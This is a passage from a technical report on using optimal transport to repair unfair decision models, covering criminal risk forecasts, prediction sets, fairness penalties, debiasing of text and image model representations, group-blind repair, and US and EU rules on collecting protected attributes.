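The gap is the difference in selection rates, summed over all pairs of age groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the one-threshold repair made about 25 fewer errors than the full repair among the 8,238 people in the test set. It adds a constant to all scores in a group, which pushed the groups further apart at other thresholds, so the overall gap became larger than before the repair.

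Jiang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression with a penalty on W1 distances, including a version that does not need the protected attribute for new people. On the crime data, where the task was to identify the 30 percent of communities with the most crime, this version had no gap between groups at a threshold of 0.5 and an error of 31 percent. This is little evidence that the method works, because a model that labels every community low-crime would also have no gap and an error of about 30 percent.

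The guarantee for new data is loose. With two groups, about 28,000 records in each are enough for 95 percent confidence that the average W1 distance to the barycenter is at most 0.1 larger in the population than in the sample. That margin is half the distance of 0.2 between the groups in the small table above.

### Forecasting violence with a model trained on White defendants

In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) apply transport to a higher-stakes decision, which is whether a US magistrate should release an arrested person at arraignment, the hearing where the court reads the charges. They used a random sample of 300,000 arraignments from one large metropolitan area to forecast whether police would arrest the person for a violent crime within 21 months of release.

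They began with 70 possible predictors and kept 21, mostly counts of earlier arrests for serious crimes and of current charges, along with age and gender. They left out race, zip code, employment history, marital status, juvenile records and minor offences to address likely objections about bias.

They then trained the classifier only on data from White defendants. A model trained without data from Black defendants cannot learn to treat the two groups differently. Its training labels are also less open to the objection that heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods has inflated the arrest counts. White defendants receive the same forecasts as they would if there were no Black defendants.

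The classifier weighted a missed violent arrest about eight times as heavily as a false alarm, so it raised many false alarms. It flagged 28 percent of White defendants in the test data, although only 7.5 percent had a violent arrest after release. Of the 13,221 it flagged, 11,246 had no violent arrest, and it missed 1,527 of the 3,502 who had one.

Training on one group did not produce parity. The same classifier flagged 41 percent of Black defendants, of whom 11 percent had a violent arrest. Since the model was identical for both groups, the difference in flagging came from the features. Black defendants were on average younger, had more prior arrests for violence and had faced their first adult charge at a younger age.

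Berk and colleagues therefore transport the features of Black defendants to the White distribution before applying the classifier. In their example, an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might receive the features of a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. They computed the transport plan with the same kind of linear program that del Barrio and colleagues used. They used 4,000 records per group because 5,000 exceeded the computer's memory.

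After transport, histograms of the most important features looked the same for both groups. This is expected, because when both groups have the same number of records, the repaired Black records can be the White records in a different order.

The plan does not cover new defendants, so Berk and colleagues fitted 21 random forests, each of which estimates one repaired feature from a person's original features. These estimates are approximate, so the groups no longer match exactly.

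### What prediction sets add

An ordinary classifier makes the same forecast whether the estimated chance of an arrest is 51 or 90 percent. Berk and colleagues therefore also use conformal prediction sets, which list every outcome that the model cannot rule out at a chosen level of confidence.

The method measures how badly each possible outcome fits the model's forecast. If the forecast probability of an arrest is p, the misfit is 1 − p for an arrest and p for no arrest. The method then finds a cutoff using White defendants who were not in the training data and whose outcomes are known. For about 95 percent of them, the misfit of the actual outcome is at or below the cutoff. A new person's set contains every outcome whose misfit is at or below this cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.6, for example, a forecast of 0.2 gives the set "no arrest", while a forecast of 0.5 gives a set with both outcomes.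 For new White defendants from the same population, the set contains the true outcome at least 95 percent of the time, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

| Prediction set | White | Black, transported | Black, estimated by the forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The classifier flagged 28 percent of White defendants, but only 3 percent had a prediction set that contained only an arrest. The model therefore could not reliably tell the two outcomes apart for most of the people it flagged. Berk and colleagues suggest that a magistrate could postpone such decisions until more information is available.

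The White and transported columns agree because of how transport works. The column for the forests, which shows a gap of four percentage points, is more informative because new defendants would go through the forests. However, Berk and colleagues appear to have measured that gap on the same 4,000 Black defendants they used to fit the transport plan. They say they have not guaranteed parity for new data.

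### Why the White distribution is the target

Moving both groups to a barycenter would give some White defendants worse forecasts than before, which Berk and colleagues wanted to avoid. They argue that their repair can make Black defendants as a class better off without making White defendants worse off (a Pareto improvement), and that this makes the repair easier to accept politically. They also point out that equality alone does not determine which distribution to use as the target, since moving White defendants to the Black distribution would also achieve parity, by flagging more people.

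Choosing one group as the target changes scores more than moving both groups to the barycenter. For the test scores from the start of the report, moving B all the way to A doubled the mean squared change. The claim of a Pareto improvement also covers only defendants. It omits the victims of violent crimes that some people may commit if courts release them because the model flags fewer defendants.

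The repair is also explicitly based on race, because it requires recording each defendant's race and changing the features of Black defendants only. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that this could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, though they think it might survive judicial scrutiny.

Whether the repaired forecasts are accurate is a harder question. The relevant outcome, they argue, is what would have happened if police had treated a Black defendant like a similar White one, and nobody can observe that. They prove that the recorded data could answer the question under two assumptions:

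- The transport map gives exactly the features that each Black defendant would have had if White.
- No unrecorded factor influences both a person's race or features and how police treat them.

Berk and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. A relative in prison, for example, could affect someone's arrest record without appearing in the data. The prediction sets' 95 percent guarantee therefore doesn't extend to Black defendants without further assumptions.

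In an appendix, they transport the recorded outcomes along with the features. The classifier then flags 30 percent of Black defendants, and its error rates nearly match those for White defendants. But the repair also lowers Black defendants' violent arrest rate in the data from 11 to 7.5 percent, so the result shows nearly equal error rates only for the altered outcomes.

### Equal scores with unequal outcomes

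Berk and colleagues give up calibration, which is unavoidable when the groups' arrest rates differ. If scores are calibrated for a group, its average score equals its arrest rate. Two groups with the same score distribution have the same average score, so the scores cannot be calibrated for both if their arrest rates differ.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and police later arrest 200 people in group A and 400 in group B. A calibrated model gives each person a risk score of either 10 or 60 percent. The higher score goes to 200 people in group A and 600 in group B, so a court that flags everyone with that score flags three times as many people in group B.

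To achieve parity, a repair could move B onto A's distribution by lowering the scores of 400 randomly chosen people in B from 60 to 10 percent. To achieve equalised odds, the court could instead flag everyone in A with the higher score and 23 percent of the others, and in B flag 77 percent of those with the higher score and nobody else. The three rules give these results:

| Rule | Group | Flagged | Arrest rate if flagged | Arrest rate if not flagged | Flagged among those later arrested | Flagged among all others |
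|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | A | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Calibrated scores | B | 60% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Parity | A | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Parity | B | 20% | 60% | 35% | 30% | 13% |
| Equalised odds | A | 38% | 36% | 10% | 69% | 31% |
| Equalised odds | B | 46% | 60% | 23% | 69% | 31% |

Under parity, a score of 10 percent means a risk of 10 percent in group A but 35 percent in group B. The court also flags 60 percent of the people in A who are later arrested, but only 30 percent of those in B. Equalised odds removes the difference in error rates, but the groups then differ in their selection rates and in what a flag implies about a person's risk.

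Better data or a better transport map cannot remove this conflict, so the developer must choose which criterion matters most. As with the supervisors' ratings in the previous section, that choice depends on whether the recorded gap reflects a real difference between the groups. Parity is easier to defend if heavier policing explains the whole difference in arrest rates, but it understates the risk in group B if the groups really differ in violence.

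### Transport cost as a training penalty

Matching whole score distributions across groups cannot achieve equalised odds. A developer could match scores separately among people with the same outcome, but nobody knows a new person's outcome when the decision is made. In *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) avoid this problem by using transport during training, when the outcomes are known.

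This method treats scores as a quantity that can move between people. Moving part of a score from one person to another costs the amount moved times the distance between their features. The penalty is the lowest total cost of turning the model's scores into fair ones. Suppose two people from different groups have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and fairness requires equal averages. Moving 0.2 from the first to the second gives both 0.6. This costs 0.2 if their features are one unit apart and 1 if they are five units apart.

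Training then minimises

(1 − α) × prediction loss + α × transport penalty,

where α sets the weight given to fairness. Buyl and De Bie smooth the transport problem so that standard training methods can handle it, and correct the penalty so that it is zero for fair scores. The trained model does not need the protected attribute to score new people.

The method handles any criterion that is a linear condition on the scores. Parity requires the groups to have equal average scores, while equalised odds requires this among people with the same outcome. The method also covers several protected attributes at once and continuous attributes such as age. Because the conditions are linear, the set of fair scores is convex, unlike the set of models with exactly equal distributions that De Lara and colleagues studied.

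This convenience weakens the guarantee because groups with equal average scores can still pass a threshold at different rates, as in the test-score example at the start of the report. Equal averages ensure equal selection rates only if each person is selected at random with probability equal to their score. A penalty also only discourages unfairness, so some may remain in the trained model, and Buyl and De Bie give no bound on how much remains for new people. The method cannot enforce calibration because calibration is not a linear condition.

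Buyl and De Bie tested the penalty with logistic regression on four datasets, using ten random train-test splits of each. For parity, its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was similar to those of a simpler penalty and the W1 method of Jiang and colleagues. For equalised odds, it clearly beat the simpler penalty on the Adult data and did better on a diabetes dataset, but no method was clearly better on Dutch census data.

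Sometimes only part of the protected attribute's influence is unfair. In *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a college where women apply more often to departments with low admission rates. The college might accept differences due to the choice of department but not unequal treatment of equally qualified applicants to the same department. Their method separates the two influences with a causal diagram, then uses optimal transport to remove only the unfair one. On the Adult data, the method raised the error rate from 18.3 to 20.6 percent. The result depends on the diagram, which the developer has to assume.

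### More than two possible decisions

A college may offer admission, a waiting-list place or a rejection, and parity then requires equal rates of all three. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, show that transport gives the lowest possible error rate for any number of groups and classes. For the best possible model, it is

min over q of Σ w_s × ½ W1(r_s, q),

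where r_s is the distribution of predicted class probabilities in group s, and q is the common distribution of decisions. This is the counterpart of the formula for the price of parity in regression, except that it gives the whole error rate, not just the increase.

The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all classes. If someone's class probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a certain prediction of the first class has probabilities 1, 0 and 0, so the distance between them is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. That prediction is wrong with probability 0.5, which is half the distance. Assigning people to classes is therefore a transport problem. In the arrest example, the lowest possible error rate is 26 percent with the fairness requirement and 22 percent without it. The parity rule in the table achieves the 26 percent.

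Xian and colleagues' repair works with any scoring model. If the developer knows how the model's scores are distributed in each group, the decisions are guaranteed to satisfy parity, and a poor model affects only their accuracy. But the repair requires knowing each person's group, and it may need a lottery among people with the same score, as in group B of the example.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the most accurate fair rule for classifying new people without using their protected attribute. The derivation covers parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, which equalises only the rates of correct predictions. For parity, the rule adjusts the probability of each class according to how strongly a person's features indicate each group. It uses the same smoothing technique as Buyl and De Bie, but it is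 not a transport map. On four datasets, including income records and face photographs, it generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods that don't use the protected attribute for new people.

Its guarantee depends on more factors than that of Xian and colleagues. The remaining unfairness is at most the developer's chosen tolerance plus terms for estimation error, including errors in predicting the outcome and the protected attribute. A poor model can therefore make the decisions unfair as well as inaccurate.

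## Repairing the internal representations of text and image models

A repair can act on a neural network's internal representation (or embedding), as well as on the input data or the predictions. This representation is the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. BERT, a language model that many fairness studies use, represents a whole biography with 768 numbers. Training determines these numbers, and no single one stands for sex or age.

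A developer therefore cannot remove information about gender by deleting a single column. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as points in the same space. A simple classifier recognised a person's gender with 94.7 percent accuracy from the 512 numbers CLIP uses to represent a photograph. Accuracy was still 94.0 percent after an earlier repair method replaced the 100 numbers that best predict gender with neutral values.

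### Why exact transport needs too much data

In principle, transport could move whole representations, just as it moves whole records, but it is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Without further assumptions, the error of a Wasserstein distance estimated from n records shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/k) in k dimensions, when k is above four. Halving the error takes about a thousand times as many records in 10 dimensions, and more than any dataset could hold in 768. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the problem, but it still appears well below 768 dimensions. In *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers*, Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023) encountered it with 28 dimensions, one for each occupation their model could predict.

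Most methods therefore avoid estimating the full transport map. Some assume a simple shape for each group's distribution, and others use a rough estimate of the distance between the groups' distributions as a penalty during training.

### Match the means, then the covariances

If the representations of groups A and B follow normal distributions, the optimal map from A to B has an explicit formula:

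T(x) = m_B + M(x − m_A), where M = Σ_A^(−1/2) (Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B Σ_A^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_A^(−1/2).

Here m_A and m_B are the groups' means. The covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B contain how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together, and the power 1/2 denotes a matrix square root. The map subtracts A's mean, stretches or shrinks the result along certain axes so that its covariance matches B's, and adds B's mean. In one dimension, M is the ratio of the standard deviations, as in the formula for the test scores. If the covariances are equal, M changes nothing and the map shifts everyone in A by the difference between the means.

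Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derive the same map in *Representation Surgery* without assuming normal distributions. Among all maps that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, it makes the smallest mean squared change that gives both groups the same means and covariances. If the distributions are not normal, the groups can still differ in other ways. The map also requires estimating 295,296 distinct variances and covariances for each group when each text is represented by 768 numbers. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that such large covariance matrices are noisy.

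### What linear erasure leaves behind

The main alternative to transport is linear erasure, which projects out the directions that predict the protected attribute. LEACE makes the smallest linear change that gives the groups equal means. A linear model trained with a standard convex loss predicts the attribute no better than a constant guess if and only if the group means are equal. Erasure applies the same operation to everyone, so unlike the transport map, it does not require knowing or guessing a new person's group.

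The difference shows when the groups have equal means but different covariances. Suppose a representation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers that average 0 in both groups. Their standard deviations are 3 and 1 in group A, and 1 and 3 in group B. Erasing the mean difference changes nothing because the means are already equal, and someone who guesses A whenever the first number is further from zero than the second, and B otherwise, is still right 80 percent of the time. A model that approves everyone whose first number exceeds 3 approves 16 percent of A and 0.1 percent of B.

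The transport map from A to B divides the first number by 3 and multiplies the second by 3, so (6, 1) becomes (2, 3). Both groups then have the same distribution, so no rule based on these numbers can distinguish them or select them at different rates.

Both methods fail on a different example. Suppose group A's members are split equally among the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Group B's are split equally among the corners of the same square rotated by 45 degrees: (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). In both groups, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so neither erasure nor the normal-distribution map changes anything. Yet the group can still be identified by checking whether one coordinate is 0. An exact transport plan would make the distributions match by moving each point to a neighbouring corner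 of the other square, at a mean squared distance of 1.17, but computing it requires the full distributions.

Abdullaev and colleagues find clusters in the representations inside language models, so a single normal distribution can describe them poorly. Their method divides both sets of representations into clusters, computes a transport plan between the cluster centres, and moves each input by a weighted average of the resulting shifts. They developed it to steer a model's behaviour, not to reduce group bias, and the averaging would be a weakness here. Each corner of A's square has two equally close targets, so averaging the two shifts would move (1, 1) to about (0.7, 0.7), where B has no members. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) studies clustered transport for models compressed by quantization, which stores their numbers at lower precision.

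### Matching covariances helps on real biographies

Singh and colleagues compared these methods on Bios, about 400,000 online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. They moved the representations of men's biographies towards those of women and then trained a simple classifier to predict occupation. A small network predicted each person's gender from the representation with 96.8 percent accuracy, so the repair did not require recorded gender for new people.

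They measured the gap in true-positive rates, meaning the difference between the shares of men and women in an occupation whom the classifier recognises as belonging to it. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over all occupations, in percentage points, followed by accuracy:

| Repair | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 / 79.9% | 16.8 / 67.6% | 14.3 / 78.6% |
| Linear erasure | 13.7 / 79.7% | 9.3 / 67.0% | 13.3 / 79.5% |
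| Means matched | 14.1 / 79.7% | 9.4 / 67.0% | 13.9 / 79.7% |
| Means and covariances matched | 9.3 / 78.5% | 7.0 / 66.0% | 8.5 / 78.3% |

For BERT and Llama 2, matching only the mean representations of men's and women's biographies did little to reduce the gap, but matching the covariances as well reduced it by about 40 percent. Much of the relevant difference between the two groups was therefore not in their means. After the repair, about 52 percent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is close to chance.

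The theory does not guarantee this reduction in the gap, because the map matches all men with all women, whereas the gap compares true-positive rates for men and women in the same occupation.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues used a classifier to predict whether tweets in African American English and Standard American English were positive or negative, and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were linked in the data. Without a repair, a stronger link produced a larger gap in true-positive rates. With either the mean shift or the full map, the gap no longer depended on the strength of the link. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the repair lowered accuracy only from 75.9 to 75.1 percent. When 95 percent of the tweets in African American English were positive, accuracy after the repair was 63.5 percent, because the classifier could no longer use dialect to predict sentiment.

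Singh and colleagues also applied these maps at each step as GPT-2 generated text, to make its output less toxic. The share of toxic completions fell from 25 to 16 percent with the mean shift and to 9 percent with the full map. Erasing the information that distinguishes toxic from harmless text suits this task less well, because the model may still produce either. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses only a shift, adding the difference between the average representations of neutral and biased sentences, multiplied by a chosen strength. This is an optimal transport map only if the two sets of representations have the same covariance and the strength is 1.

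### Wasserstein penalties during training

A developer who can retrain the network may not need a map at all. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, add a penalty to the training objective of image classifiers:

prediction loss + λ × W2(predictions for A, predictions for B)².

With a single output, the squared distance is the average squared difference between the groups' scores at equal ranks, so estimating it from a small batch of examples takes little computation.

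Jourdan and colleagues extended the method to the 28 occupations in Bios, using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. To avoid comparing distributions in 28 dimensions, they penalised a separate one-dimensional distance for each occupation they wanted to repair. Each distance compares only men and women who actually have that occupation, so the penalty targets the gap in true-positive rates. The penalty does not account for how scores for different occupations vary together.

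They chose the occupations "surgeon", where the unpenalised model favoured men by more than 10 percentage points, and "model", where it favoured women by as much. They left out other occupations with too little data, such as DJ, which had fewer than 100 women. The penalty almost halved the gap for "model", whereas neutralising pronouns and first names in the biographies had barely changed it. Accuracy fell slightly, and training took about 70 hours instead of 36.

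Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, apply the penalty to a hidden layer instead of the predictions:

1. BERT, which stays fixed throughout, converts each text into a representation.
2. A small network learns to predict the protected attribute from the representation and then also stays fixed.
3. Another small network learns the actual task, such as predicting occupation.
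4. A penalty discourages the task network's hidden layer from depending on the attribute network's hidden layer.

The penalty is the W1 distance between a set of real pairs, in which both hidden layers come from the same text, and a set of shuffled pairs, in which they come from different texts. If the layers are independent, shuffling makes no difference and the distance is zero. Another network, the critic, estimates the distance by learning to score real and shuffled pairs as differently as possible, with a limit on how steeply its scores may change. After training, the developer keeps only BERT and the task network, so they don't need to know new people's groups.

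Leteno and colleagues tested the method on Bios and on Moji, a set of tweets labelled by dialect and sentiment. The last column shows how often a fresh classifier, trained on the finished task network's hidden layer, recovers the protected attribute:

| Data | Training | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Attribute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | No penalty | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Bios | Penalty | 82.4% | 11.0 | 96.5% |
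| Moji | No penalty | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% |
| Moji | Penalty | 75.2% | 8.6 | 86.9% |

The penalty reduced the gap by about a quarter on Bios and by more than three quarters on Moji, without lowering accuracy. With representations from a newer language model, the gap on Bios fell from 13.9 to 10.0 points, and accuracy fell from 85.5 to 85.2 percent.

The attribute network can also be trained on texts other than biographies. When Leteno and colleagues trained it on 8,640 synthetic sentences, it still recognised gender in Bios with 98.1 percent accuracy, and the gap was 11.1 points. Training it on descriptions with gendered words removed reduced its accuracy to 75 percent on average, and the gap was 13.2 points. Adding a penalty that aligned these descriptions with the biographies restored the accuracy to 98 percent and reduced the gap to 11.3 points.

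### A low penalty is not a guarantee

On both datasets, the fresh classifier recovered the attribute almost as often with the penalty as without it. The total variation guarantee for repaired records requires that nobody can tell the groups apart, so it does not apply to these representations, and another model trained on the same hidden layer could still discriminate.

Part of the reason is that the Wasserstein distance depends on scale, so a network can bring the penalty close to zero by shrinking all the values in its hidden layer. A newly trained classifier can then scale them back up.

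Giving the penalty 100 times as much weight reduced recovery on Bios from 96.7 to 77.7 percent, which is still far above chance. It also lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and widened the gap from 11.0 to 12.1 points. Results for other methods show that hiding the attribute and equalising true-positive rates are different goals. The method with the lowest recovery on Bios, 76.3 percent, had a gap of 15.7 points, larger than with no fairness measure. Another had a gap of only 9.6 points, although recovery of gender from its hidden layer was 100 percent.

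Leteno and colleagues prove that the penalty limits unfairness, but the limit includes other terms, one of which depends on the attribute network's error rate. For yes-or-no decisions about two equally large groups, the true gap in selection rates can exceed the gap between the predicted groups by up to four times that error rate, which is 4 percentage points on Bios (1 percent error) and 46 points on Moji (11.5 percent error). Another term grows with the share of texts for which either network's prediction is uncertain.

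A low transport penalty does not guarantee fairer decisions, as an attempt to reproduce a medical application shows. FairCLIP, a 2024 method, fine-tunes CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes. The model scores how well each scan matches its notes, and the penalty is the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed transport cost, between each group's scores and those of all patients. In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) used the resulting models to detect glaucoma. With race as the protected attribute, the penalty reduced the distance for Black patients from about 12,000 to 31, but the parity gap was 11.8 points, compared with 8.8 after fine-tuning without the penalty.

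Detection also got worse, with the AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen patient with glaucoma scores higher than one without it) falling from 0.70 to 0.66. The parity gaps varied so much between the three runs that their increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement. Bakker and colleagues also found that FairCLIP's official code did not match its published description. Their corrected version did not reliably improve fairness or accuracy either.

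One possible reason is that the penalty and the diagnosis use different scores. The penalty is based on how well each scan matches its own clinical note, while the diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to the phrase "A photo of glaucoma" or to "A photo of non-glaucoma". Equalising the note-matching scores across groups does not necessarily equalise the scores used for diagnosis.

### Finding the image regions behind a bias

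Transport can also help locate the source of a bias. Ratz, Hu and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness Explainability using Optimal Transport with Applications in Image Classification*, worked with CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. A fixed, pre-trained network represented each photograph by 2,048 numbers. A classifier used these numbers and the person's gender to predict whether the person looked attractive or young, or had a beard. The repair moves the final scores to their barycenter without changing the representation, so it needs each person's gender.

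| Prediction | AUC before | AUC after | KS gap before | KS gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.855 | 0.769 | 0.447 | 0.011 |
| Beard | 0.941 | 0.731 | 0.896 | 0.010 |
| Young | 0.858 | 0.810 | 0.323 | 0.013 |

Parity is not a desirable goal in beard detection, and enforcing it greatly reduces accuracy. Ratz and colleagues chose this task because a beard has a known place in the image, which makes it easy to see when a model relies on other parts of the image.

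To find the regions, they calculated how much the repair changed each person's score and marked the largest changes. They then retrained the network to predict from the photograph alone whether the change was large. Finally, they applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output.

For the original beard model, Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the mouth and chin, which would suggest that the model was working properly. For the retrained network, it highlighted regions associated with gender, where features such as receding hairlines, blond hair and earrings appear. A developer can use the second map to decide where to look for the bias, but it does not prove that the original model used those regions, because the retrained network may have learned to recognise gender in its own way.

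### Vision-language methods that do not use transport

FairCLIP uses a transport penalty, but two recent methods for CLIP and similar models rely on projection alone. Zhao and colleagues use a form of linear erasure. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, remove the directions it uses, and repeat. They then add the same neutral values to every representation along the removed directions, which preserves some accuracy without revealing anyone's group. The table shows how often a new linear classifier recovered each attribute after they had removed directions for that attribute:

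| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing more directions also destroys other information. After Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for age, a classifier identified gender correctly only 55.5 percent of the time. They tested only linear classifiers, so a non-linear one might recover more, as in the example with equal means and different covariances.

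Hiding most of the linear information about gender had a limited effect on decisions. In a task with 52 occupations, removing five directions reduced one CLIP model's parity gap from 11.6 to 9.9 points and its accuracy from 52.2 to 51.3 percent.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no data labelled by group. A language model writes pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and the difference between their representations gives the gender direction. A formula then shrinks each representation's component along this direction without removing it completely.

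Suppose a representation of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along the gender direction and 0.8 at right angles to it. Full projection removes the 0.6 and, after rescaling to length 1, leaves a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the original. The formula leaves a gender component of 0.24 and a similarity of 0.92. The remaining gender component is 40 percent of the original one, and the loss of similarity is 40 percent of the loss under full projection.

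This limit on lost similarity is a geometric guarantee. Lian and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee performance on particular tasks. It also does not guarantee that the groups will have equal distributions, because the method never compares those distributions. In the experiments, the method worked better for image search than for classification. In searches of 30,000 captioned photographs with gender-neutral queries, a measure of gender imbalance in the results fell from 20.3 to 11.8, while the share of searches that found the right image among the top five barely changed, from 91.0 to 90.4 percent. When CLIP classified hair colour, the average gap in true-positive rates between groups defined by gender and age fell only from 25.1 to 23.6 points.

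## Repair when nobody's group is recorded

Most of the repairs so far require people's group labels, either for every new decision or at least while the developer fits the repair. Many organisations don't have these labels. A developer can estimate them, as the next section describes for archived records, or do without them. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) constructs a single map for everybody. The developer fits it using unlabelled records and each group's distribution in the wider population, for example from a census.

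### Laws on collecting and using the protected attribute

US credit law restricts both collecting and using the group attribute. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. They may ask to test their own compliance if answering is optional, and they must ask when someone applies for certain home loans, so that regulators can monitor lending.

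A group-aware repair can be unlawful even when the group data is available. Another rule, § 1002.6, bars lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it (US Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2014). Similarly, after Ricci v. DeStefano, the case about New Haven's firefighter exams, an employer who adjusts each candidate's score by race risks a discrimination claim.

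Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that gave lenders a legal reason to repair their models. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical analysis from the National Consumer Law Center. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page describes a final rule of 22 April 2026, in which the bureau declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The rule also stops lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July 2026, but *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.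 The change weakens lenders' legal reason to repair a model but does not lift the restrictions on group-aware repair.

The European Union has moved towards allowing more use of sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Zhou and Mareček's earlier description of the Act is therefore out of date. They wrote that it would let developers collect protected attributes in regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) to audit a model, but not to train one. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems will apply only from 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

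According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers and users of AI systems may now process data on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and health where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit an audit or a one-off repair better than a group-aware map that needs everyone's ethnicity for every new decision. They may also favour group-blind methods, because individual records are harder to justify as strictly necessary if population statistics are enough. Sex and age are not on the Act's list of special categories.

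Even where the law permits asking people which group they belong to, they may not answer. Zhou and Mareček give the example of a bank that surveys a hundred thousand customers about their background. Few may reply, and the response rate may differ between groups.

### One map for everybody

Suppose a score can take a finite number of values. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares of groups A and B with value i, and pᵢ the share of all people with that value. A transport plan moves an amount γᵢⱼ from value i to value j. It splits everyone at value i in the same way, whatever their group, with weight γᵢⱼ/pᵢ at each new value j.

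After the repair, the share of group A at value j is the sum of aᵢ × γᵢⱼ/pᵢ over all i, and the share of group B is the same sum with bᵢ. Zhou and Mareček's condition for total repair is that these shares are equal for every j:

Σᵢ γᵢⱼ × Vᵢ = 0, where Vᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ)/pᵢ.

Vᵢ is positive for values more common in group A and negative for values more common in group B. The developer can compute pᵢ from the unlabelled records and take aᵢ and bᵢ from population statistics.

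This condition rules out invertible maps, which keep the most information because they never send two different scores to the same score. If an invertible map turned two different distributions into one, reversing it would have to turn that one distribution back into both, which is impossible. A group-blind repair must therefore merge different scores or randomise them.

Three possible scores are enough to show how much this can cost:

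| Score | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The groups' shares differ by 0.3 at a score of 40, by 0 at 50 and by −0.3 at 60. For every new score j, the condition becomes

0.3 × (weight moved from 40 to j) = 0.3 × (weight moved from 60 to j).

People who scored 40 and people who scored 60 must therefore have the same chance of receiving each repaired score. The repair can give everyone 50, but then the scores no longer differ. Or it can keep the overall distribution of scores by giving each person 40 or 60 with equal probability, so that half the people who scored 40 receive 60 and half of those who scored 60 receive 40.

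| Repair, with equally large groups | Mean squared change |
|---|---|
| Group-aware, to the barycenter | 15 |
| Group-blind, everyone receives 50 | 70 |
| Group-blind, coin toss between 40 and 60 | 140 |

Any group-blind repair of this score that achieves parity has a mean squared change of at least 70, which equals the variance of the original scores. The repair with the smallest change therefore removes all the information in the score. The group-aware repair changes scores much less because it can raise a score of 50 in group A and lower a score of 50 in group B.

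A repair made without group labels distorts the scores less when the groups alternate along the scale. If group A is more common at 40 and 60, and group B at 50 and 70, the map can merge neighbouring scores. But people usually want a repair when one group dominates the low scores and the other the high ones, and the map then has to treat opposite ends of the scale alike.

### Computing the map

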